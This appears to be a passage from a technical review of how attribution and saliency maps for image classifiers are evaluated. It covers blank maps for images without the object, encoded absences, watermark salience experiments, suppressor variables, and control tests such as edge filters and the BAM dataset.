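Most scores aren't useful when the object is missing, because the mask is empty. Mass accuracy is 0 for any map with some importance in it and undefined for a blank map. Rank accuracy is always undefined because it divides by the number of pixels in the mask, which is zero. The pointing game counts every map as a miss. A blank map might be the right answer, but it can't score well on any of these measures.

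Brandt and colleagues wrote special rules for such cases when they scored maps of their hand-built network. If the reference is empty, a blank map scores 1.00 and any other map 0.50. A map that marks nothing also gets a precision of 1.00, even if it should have marked something. Grad-CAM produces no negative values, so its precision on pixels that lower the class score was 1.00, although its recall was 0.19. The average of the two was 0.59, higher than Guided Backpropagation's 0.52.

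Benchmarks usually avoid the problem by scoring only images that contain the element. The tests with the green rectangle on traffic signs and with coloured crosses did this, and CLEVR-XAI leaves out questions whose answer is "no". Domeniconi and colleagues do not have this problem because all their images contain a shape.

Identity-based ground truth does not test maps for the answer "absent", so a method could mark a random spot on every image without the object without lowering its score. Such images are common in medicine. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, point out that it is unclear what an explanation should be when a scan shows nothing abnormal. A doctor could describe which typical tumour features are missing from the scan, but existing tools cannot.

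*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compares maps with experts' outlines of tumours, but a healthy brain has no such outline. If one scan in ten showed a tumour, the paper's models would miss between 0.7 and 4.4 tumours per 1,000 scans. A doctor would especially want to know why the models classified those scans as "no tumour".

### What a map of an empty image should show

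A blank map is one possible ground truth for an image without the object, because there is nothing to mark. But a blank map looks the same whether the network searches the image carefully or outputs "absent" for every image. It is also hard to display, because software often scales each map to its largest value, which turns tiny nonzero values into bright spots.

Alternatively, the map could mark the whole area the network had to search. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that an explanation of "no tumour" should include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. If tumours have a known minimum size, a "net" of healthy pixels is enough, as long as its gaps are smaller than that size.

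Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels and the element is a solid green 4 × 4 square. A black pixel rules out every square that would cover it. A grid of black pixels spaced four apart, across and down, therefore rules out every possible square, using only 16 × 16 = 256 of the 4,096 pixels. Shifting the grid gives 16 equally good grids, which together contain every pixel exactly once, so no pixel is more important than another. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about tumours, which can appear anywhere in the brain. Most attribution methods rank pixels, but here there are no differences in importance to rank. Using the whole image as the mask would not help, because every map would then have a mass accuracy of 1.00.

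The map could also mark the empty place where the element would have been. If the element has a fixed place, the mask from the other images still applies. If it has a few set places, the mask can cover all of them, as in XAI-TRIS. If positions are random, there is no such place, because the program that builds the images draws coordinates only when it has an element to paste, and nothing in an image without the element favours one position over another.

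*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea of an empty place to handwritten digits. Its method finds background pixels that must stay empty for the network to keep its answer. For a 3, these might be the gaps that would make it an 8 if filled. Digits suit this approach because they are centred, so a missing stroke has a fairly definite place, and because an absent stroke leaves only black pixels, which in ordinary photographs can be part of an object.

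### When the score comes from a constant

A small example shows how the common methods behave. Let the green square have one fixed place, and let m be the average greenness of the 16 pixels there, with 1 for green and 0 for black. The network's score for "absent" is

2 − 5m

Without the square, m is 0 and the score is 2. With the square, m is 1 and the score is −3. The next table gives the maps for "absent" on both images, as totals over the 16 pixels. The maps are 0 everywhere else.

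| Method | Image without the square | Image with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −5 | −5 |
| Input × Gradient | 0 | −5 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0 | −5 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-green baseline | +5 | 0 |

On the empty image, the model's score comes entirely from the constant 2 and no pixel contributes to it, so the blank map from Input × Gradient is faithful. The gradient marks the empty place because adding green there would lower the score. On the image with the square, the square gets negative importance, which some evaluation metrics discard before comparing the map with the mask.

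Integrated Gradients marks the place where the square is missing only if its baseline contains the square, which is the right comparison for explaining an absence. The usual black baseline also lacks the square, so there is no difference to explain.

Even the plain gradient can fail. Suppose the network first passes the average greenness a through a detector, m = ReLU(2a − 1). On the empty image, 2a − 1 is −1, so the detector is off, small changes to the pixels have no effect, and the gradient map is blank too.

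If the square can move, m might be the best match anywhere in the image. In a completely black image, all positions tie, and the gradient depends on how the software breaks the tie. With some noise in the background, the gradient marks the block that looks most like a square. According to Chockler and Halpern, a radiologist does something similar when pointing out the most suspicious region and explaining why it is harmless. But the marked block's location varies from image to image and depends on the network, so the program that draws the images cannot supply a mask for it.

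### Encoded absences

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study networks that use missing objects as evidence. They define an encoded absence by comparing a unit's activation with and without a concept, meaning a family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept in an image x if adding the concept lowers its activation:

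z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

A network can build a unit that is active when a concept is missing by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a source of positive activation. The positive activation can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant. In the score 2 − 5m, the weight is −5 and the constant is 2.

Standard maps show only the effects of things in the image, so they miss encoded absences. When the network answers "absent", the element is not in the image, so its negative effect cannot appear in the map. Hesse and colleagues therefore also explain a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. In the example, computing the map for "absent" on an image with the square shows the square's total of −5. They also search for the image patches that activate a unit least, to find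 what suppresses it.

The first test used a small hand-built network modelled on motion detection in flies. One of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. For a left-to-right sequence, an Integrated Gradients map showed only the motion that raised this output. For a sequence with motion in both directions, the explanation of the same output showed that right-to-left motion lowered it.

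Their second test was a presence task, in which they trained a two-layer network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Half of the 20,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, contained a single green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and their number did not depend on the class. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered the average score for "absent" from 0.22 to −0.11.

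This network had no constants, so its positive activation for "absent" came from the red and blue pixels. Integrated Gradients marked those pixels on images without green. They raised the score but were equally common in both classes, and the map did not show that green mattered. Non-target attribution assigned negative importance to the green pixel.

The correct map of an empty image therefore depends on how the network computes its output. A blank map of contributions is right for 2 − 5m but wrong for this network, although both detect that a green element is missing. Scoring against an empty mask would count the red and blue pixels as errors even though the network uses them.

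With non-target attribution, benchmarks could test explanations of "absent" using their existing masks. They could compute the map for "absent" on images that contain the object and check whether the negative importance falls on the object. This adds little for a network that outputs a single score, because its map for "absent" is the map for "present" with the signs reversed. It also doesn't test the map a user would see for an image without the object.

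### Absences in photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel, or feature map, in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The next table gives the average activations.

| Image | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
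| Unchanged | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a most activating patch | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| With a least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Some difference was to be expected because the patches were selected for their low activation, so the size of the drop is better evidence than these counts. A patch covers less than 5% of an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, but it reduced the average activation in VGG19 by two thirds.

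Some channels that were important for one class responded negatively to similar classes. For example, a channel that supported "Border Collie" responded negatively to patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This suggests that the network recognises a breed partly by ruling out similar breeds. The researchers chose the clearest three of eight patches by hand, so the examples are only illustrations.

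To find out whether suppression affects decisions, Hesse and colleagues pasted eight patches near the borders of each image, choosing patches that least activate the image's most important channel. ResNet-50 changed its answer on 84% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches can also add evidence for another class, as a patch showing a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed on 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore came from evidence for other classes. Hesse and colleagues regard 8.2% as a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel.

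### A missing patch as a shortcut

A network can also rely on an absence that its designers never intended. In a well-known collection of skin photographs, harmless lesions often appear next to colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this by adding artificial patches to all the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. They then tried to stop the network from using the patches, with a penalty like the one in Toy Color:

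penalty = λ × |importance inside the patch| / (size of the patch + 0.00001)

The tiny number prevents division by zero when there is no patch. On malignant training images, the mask is empty and the penalty is 0. On benign images, the standard version penalises only the patch's effect on the score for "benign". The network can still learn to lower the score for "malignant" when a patch is present, and so treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The improved version also penalises the patch's effect on the score for "malignant".

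| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both scores | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On images without patches, the network's accuracy of 0.81 equals that of a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method largely removes the bias, but the last column suggests that much of it remains. When the malignant images had patches, the network recognised only 43% of them, though this was much better than the 17% with the standard penalty. The improved penalty also did best on reversed patches for a vision transformer, and when the training bias was weaker.

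The extra maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training in this experiment, and that computation grows with the number of classes. Negative importance can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues checked their results by adding the patch to malignant images. This lowered the average score for "malignant" from −0.06 to −0.73.

### Absence in hand-built networks

Brandt and colleagues built a network by hand that allows a direct test on images where a pattern is missing. An image belongs to one of the network's classes only if a certain pattern is missing from all of the first four cells of its 3 by 3 grid. They used those four cells as the ground truth, and none of the 14 attribution methods they tested fully marked them.

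They explain the failure much as in the ReLU detector example. When the pattern is missing, the units that detect it are off, and most methods pass nothing back through units that are off. The class score is high because of a constant that isn't tied to any pixel. They also note that Integrated Gradients, which did best overall, compares the image with a darker one. This suits classes that require a pattern but not classes that require its absence.

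Another class requires exactly one of two patterns, A or B. When only A is present, the reference covers both A and the place where B is missing. Only Deconvnet, LIME and a version of SHAP marked both, and only partly. Deconvnet marks the missing B because B would help to satisfy "A or B", but it ignores that B would also violate "not both". A score based only on location would count this as a success even though Deconvnet marked the place for the wrong reason.

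In *BEAM*, a later benchmark made with researchers at Twente and Delft, Brandt and colleagues again found that attribution methods do not explain cases where an image belongs to a class because a feature is absent. The methods do not give the explanation that Brandt and colleagues want, but each map may still be correct by its own definition. For example, a blank Input × Gradient map can list contributions correctly without showing the user which feature the network checked for.

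### Showing what would change the answer

Another way to explain an absence is to change the image until the classifier gives the opposite answer, which shows what would have to be there. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that methods based on hiding parts of an image are less informative when the answer is "no tumour".

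The program finds the most similar image that the classifier labelled as diseased, and the pixels in it that were enough for that label. It then selects a small area at the same location in the original image and moves the pixel values there step by step towards those of the diseased image. If the classifier's label for the original image doesn't change, the program tries a larger area.

The test used 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that the classifiers had labelled as healthy, including some that showed disease. The best version changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans while staying within a set limit on how different the new image could look. It changed the answer for 67% of the skin photographs, with a looser limit.

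These tests need no mask, because they succeed when a small edit changes the classifier's output. They don't check whether the edit looks like a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable for auditing a classifier, since a tiny, medically meaningless change that produces the output "tumour" reveals a fault. The edit's location comes from another patient's image or a doctor's choice, so it doesn't show which parts of the image the classifier used.

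## Whether a map marks the object because the network uses it or because it stands out

Even when the element is present, a map can score well for the wrong reason. A shape pasted onto a background has sharp edges and often a striking colour, so a method that responds to either will mark it whatever the network has learned.

An edge-detection filter shows how large this effect can be. The Laplace filter sums the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so it gives 0 in flat areas and larger values at edges. On the black image with a 4 by 4 green square, its absolute values add up to 16 inside the square and 16 just outside it. Its mass accuracy is therefore 0.50, the same as network C's true gradient, even though it uses no network. On a 64 by 64 pixel image, a uniform map scores only 0.004. The filter's highest values are at the square's corners,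 so it also always scores a hit in the pointing game.

### The same watermark in three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps depend more on what a network has learned or on what stands out in the image. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and a light, translucent watermark made of a logo and some text. They prepared three versions of the photographs:

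- **Tied to class:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- **Unrelated to class:** 50% of the dogs and 50% of the cats have it.
- **Absent:** no photograph has it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. In the main experiment, the watermark was always at the top centre. The next table gives the networks' accuracy as the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, where 0.5 is chance.

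| Watermark in training | Tested with it tied to class | Tested with it unrelated | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Unrelated to class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that these networks had learned to use it as a shortcut. The second group did about equally well on all three test sets.

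Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and two versions of relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took absolute values and divided the average importance of the watermark pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image. A result of 1 means the watermark gets no extra importance. The next table gives the averages for photographs with the watermark.

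| Method | Tied to class in training | Unrelated in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The image's own pixel values | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, the five methods averaged between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a value of 1.8 corresponds to a mass accuracy of about 0.22 when the watermark is used as the mask.

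The first column is only slightly higher than the second, but it should be much higher if the maps mainly showed which pixels identify the class. The highest values come from networks that had never seen a watermark. Clark and colleagues express this with R², the share of the variation in a score that one factor explains. Across all three groups of networks, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied or unrelated to class in training explained only 2% to 3%. Random positions gave very similar results.

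Clark and colleagues conclude that importance depends mostly on salience, or how much something stands out in the test image. To separate brightness from edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the lightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks.

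The formula for Integrated Gradients helps explain this, because it multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually 0. If the average gradient is 0.1 everywhere, a bright pixel of value 0.9 gets an importance of 0.09 and a dark one of value 0.2 gets 0.02. After inversion, their values are 0.1 and 0.8, so the originally bright pixel gets 0.01 and the originally dark one gets 0.08. Deconvnet and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark after inversion, which suggests that they respond more to its edges than to its brightness.

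A second study changed the lightness of whole photographs, 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs. In one training set, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third, all photographs had the same distribution of lightness.

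The accuracy of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on test photographs from the second, which shows that they relied heavily on lightness. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of importance on the lightness values depended mainly on the test photograph. It was higher for brightened photographs and lower for darkened ones, whatever the training set. The fifth method, Deconvnet, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened photographs, but only for networks trained with lightness tied to class.

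But the measure cannot fully separate the networks. The lightness values also contain the outlines of the animals and vehicles, so even a network that ignores overall brightness needs those values.

### Suppressors

A watermark that is unrelated to the class can still act as a suppressor. It partly covers the photograph, so the network may need to subtract its effect to recover what is underneath. The earlier two-value example is the simplest case. Its inputs are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and the model x₁ − x₂ removes the noise n and leaves the signal s.

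Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, use a more general version:

x₁ = a₁s + d₁n and x₂ = d₂n

The weights that recover s exactly are 1/a₁ for x₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂) for x₂. If a₁ and d₂ are both 1 and d₁ is 3, the weights are 1 and −3, so a gradient map would put three quarters of its importance on x₂, the input that carries no information about the label.

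In one medical example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex has high importance might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

### Two standards for importance

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an attribution method should give importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They list gradients, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that violate it. Deletion tests do not detect the violation, because removing x₂ makes the model less accurate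 even though x₂ is not associated with the label, so a map that marks x₂ scores well.

Their main argument is practical. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove a bias from the other inputs. The two cases call for different responses, and an auditor cannot tell from an importance score for sex which one applies.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) defends the opposite standard for most uses. It compares two versions of the Shapley value. The first breaks the correlations between inputs, so it credits only those the model uses. The second keeps the correlations, so it can also credit an input the model never receives, if that input is correlated with one it does. In a test on loan applications, setting the highest-ranked inputs to their average values reduced the predicted risk of default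 much faster with the first version's ranking, which makes that version more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

The second version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The second version recovered more of those 40 genes than the first. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and that being true to the model is best when the aim is to explain the model.

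Keeping the links between inputs does not remove suppressors, however. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

A glucose reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but is normal for a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate at breakfast. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe correct this with a causal diagram, which is rarely available for the pixels of a photograph.

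They also point out that testing each input separately for association with the label is too narrow. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude both shapes in the XOR task of XAI-TRIS.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "use" an input. Let s = 1 and n = 5, so that x₁ = 6, x₂ = 5 and the output is 1. If the noise n rises to 7, the inputs become 8 and 7, and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example to question whether the model bases its decision on x₂ at all. But if only x₂ is changed to 7, the output falls to −1. The first kind of change occurs naturally in the data, while the second tests how the model computes its answer.

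Researchers still disagree about whether to break the links between inputs. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey described one group who recommend doing so in almost all cases, and another who object that this tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

For identity-based ground truth, both sides agree that a map should mark the element, at least when its pixels are associated with the label and the network uses them. They disagree about whether a map should also assign importance to suppressors in the surroundings.

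### The watermark result if a map should show what the network uses

All five methods clearly failed the association requirement in the watermark experiment, because they gave an uninformative watermark almost as much importance as an informative one. The result is less clear if a map should show whatever the network uses.

First, the watermark was not the only cue. A network that used only the watermark would rank a dog above a cat whenever the dog had the watermark and the cat did not, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the 32% of pairs where both or neither had it, the network would be right half the time, so its accuracy would be 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Using the animals alone gave about 0.90. Even the networks that learned the shortcut would therefore have lost accuracy if they had stopped using the animals. In presence benchmarks, by contrast, the network cannot be accurate without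 using the element.

The other networks may also have responded to the watermark. Those trained without it became less accurate when it appeared, and did worst when most of the dogs had it. This suggests that the unfamiliar watermark pushed their scores towards "cat". If so, a map that marked the watermark would be correct, even though the networks had learned nothing about watermarks.

Second, taking absolute values hides the watermark's net effect on the score. Suppose the watermark's pixels contribute +3 and −1 to the "dog" score in a network that uses the shortcut, and +2 and −2 in a network that cancels the watermark out. The absolute values add up to 4 in both networks, but the signed values add up to +2 in the first and 0 in the second, which would distinguish them.

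Third, a method that measures contributions should give the watermark's area more importance when the watermark is there, so the high R² for its presence is not in itself a fault. The R² of 2% to 3% for the link to class comes from photographs with and without the watermark, and the link has little effect on those without it. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that the link explains about 10% to 20% of the variation among photographs that have the watermark.

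Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses these maps to find shortcuts, because they usually have one network and no comparison group. A network that relies on the watermark might give it an importance of 1.8, but a network that doesn't rely on it, or an edge filter, might give it 1.7. The accuracy table is a much more reliable way to detect the shortcut, because it shows how accuracy changes when the watermark stops matching the class.

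Clark and colleagues used one type of convolutional network, kept the default settings for nearly all methods, and did not test Grad-CAM. They suggest that future benchmarks should use informative elements that blend into the background.

### Edge filters and untrained networks as controls

The simplest control is to score an edge filter on the same images and masks, as in XAI-TRIS. A method with a mass accuracy of 0.50 on the green square, for example, does no better than the filter.

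Another control is to recompute the maps for a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues did this and found that the maps from some widely used methods hardly depended on the weights. A benchmark can make the comparison more exact by scoring both sets of maps against the masks, as in the Focus test of Grad-CAM on grid images.

On a plain black background, this control can show that a score is guaranteed. An Input × Gradient map can only mark the green square, so its mass accuracy is 1.00 for any network, trained or not, with a nonzero gradient on the square.

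If the maps score similarly for the trained and untrained networks, the score reveals little about what training has taught the network. The maps may still be correct, because an untrained network's output may also depend on a bright square.

### The same lesions on two backgrounds

Researchers can also keep the element and change the background. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (2021), Budding, Eitel and colleagues trained networks to distinguish images with two artificial lesions from images with none. The lesions were circles 10 pixels across in images of 140 by 192 pixels. Two datasets had identical lesions in the same positions, but one had brain scans as backgrounds and the other had Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern. The networks averaged 98.3% accuracy on the noise and 94.2% on the scans.

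The ranking of the methods depended on whether the background was a brain scan or noise. The plain gradient did relatively well on both. One version of relevance propagation did well on the brain scans but less well on the noise, while PatternNet did better on the noise. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background instead of marking only the lesions. The gradient and two other methods also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly in the brain scans.

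Much of this is hard to see in one of the three scores, which measures how often a random lesion pixel ranks above a random background pixel. Nearly all methods scored well on it. But the two lesions cover only about 157 of 26,880 pixels. If 5% of the background ranks above the lesions, the score is still 0.95, even though the top of the map contains more than eight times as many background pixels as lesion pixels. Budding and colleagues therefore trust two scores that focus on the highest-ranked pixels more.

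Changing the background also changed the networks, since each dataset had its own. Budding and colleagues multiplied the lesions into the background, so a lesion's brightness depends on what is beneath it. A network may have to compare the lesion with its surroundings, and it could do this differently in noise than in brain scans. Some differences between the maps may therefore faithfully reflect differences between the networks.

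### One image, two networks

The most direct control keeps the image the same and changes what the network has to learn. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced the BAM dataset for this purpose. They pasted 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination has 1,000 images, 100,000 in total. The objects are a third to half the size of the scene and appear at random positions.

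They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either part of the image to check what each network needed:

| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With 10 classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The object is therefore essential to the first network and slightly harmful to the second. Its edges and colours are the same in both cases, so a method that responds only to what stands out should produce the same map for both networks.

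Yang and Kim scaled each map to values between 0 and 1, kept only positive importance, and proposed three measures:

- **Model contrast** is the average importance of the object's pixels in the object network minus their average in the scene network. Higher is better.
- **Input dependence** uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which a region has less importance when it contains the object than when it shows the original scene. Chance is about 50%.
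- **Input independence** tests a dog-like patch that the researchers have adjusted until it barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the region's importance by less than 10%.

An edge filter ignores the network, so its model contrast is exactly 0. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of the plain gradient. The only method that scored higher than Grad-CAM, by a small margin, was TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept and does not produce a map.

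Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. On input independence, most of the other methods gave the patch much more importance in over 80% of the images, even though it had almost no effect on the output. Yang and Kim note that methods that multiply by the pixel values, such as Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, are likely to react to anything visible. The inverted-colour experiment later supported this explanation.

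They also varied how informative the object was. They trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image in one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest images had a dog in all ten networks' training sets. With dogs in six classes or fewer, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With dogs in seven or more, it made almost no difference. Grad-CAM's importance for the dog followed this pattern closely. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed and kept showing the dog's edges.

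Model contrast has a weakness because it depends on how a method spreads its values, which favours smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's over speckled gradient maps. For example, one method might give the object an average of 0.8 in the object network and 0.2 in the scene network, for a contrast of 0.6. Another might produce a few extreme pixels, which shrink everything else when the map is scaled, so its averages are 0.08 and 0.02. Both methods give the object four times as much attribution in the object network as in the scene network, but the second method's contrast is only 0.06. BAM's objects are also large, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so its success on BAM does not show that it would find small objects as reliably.
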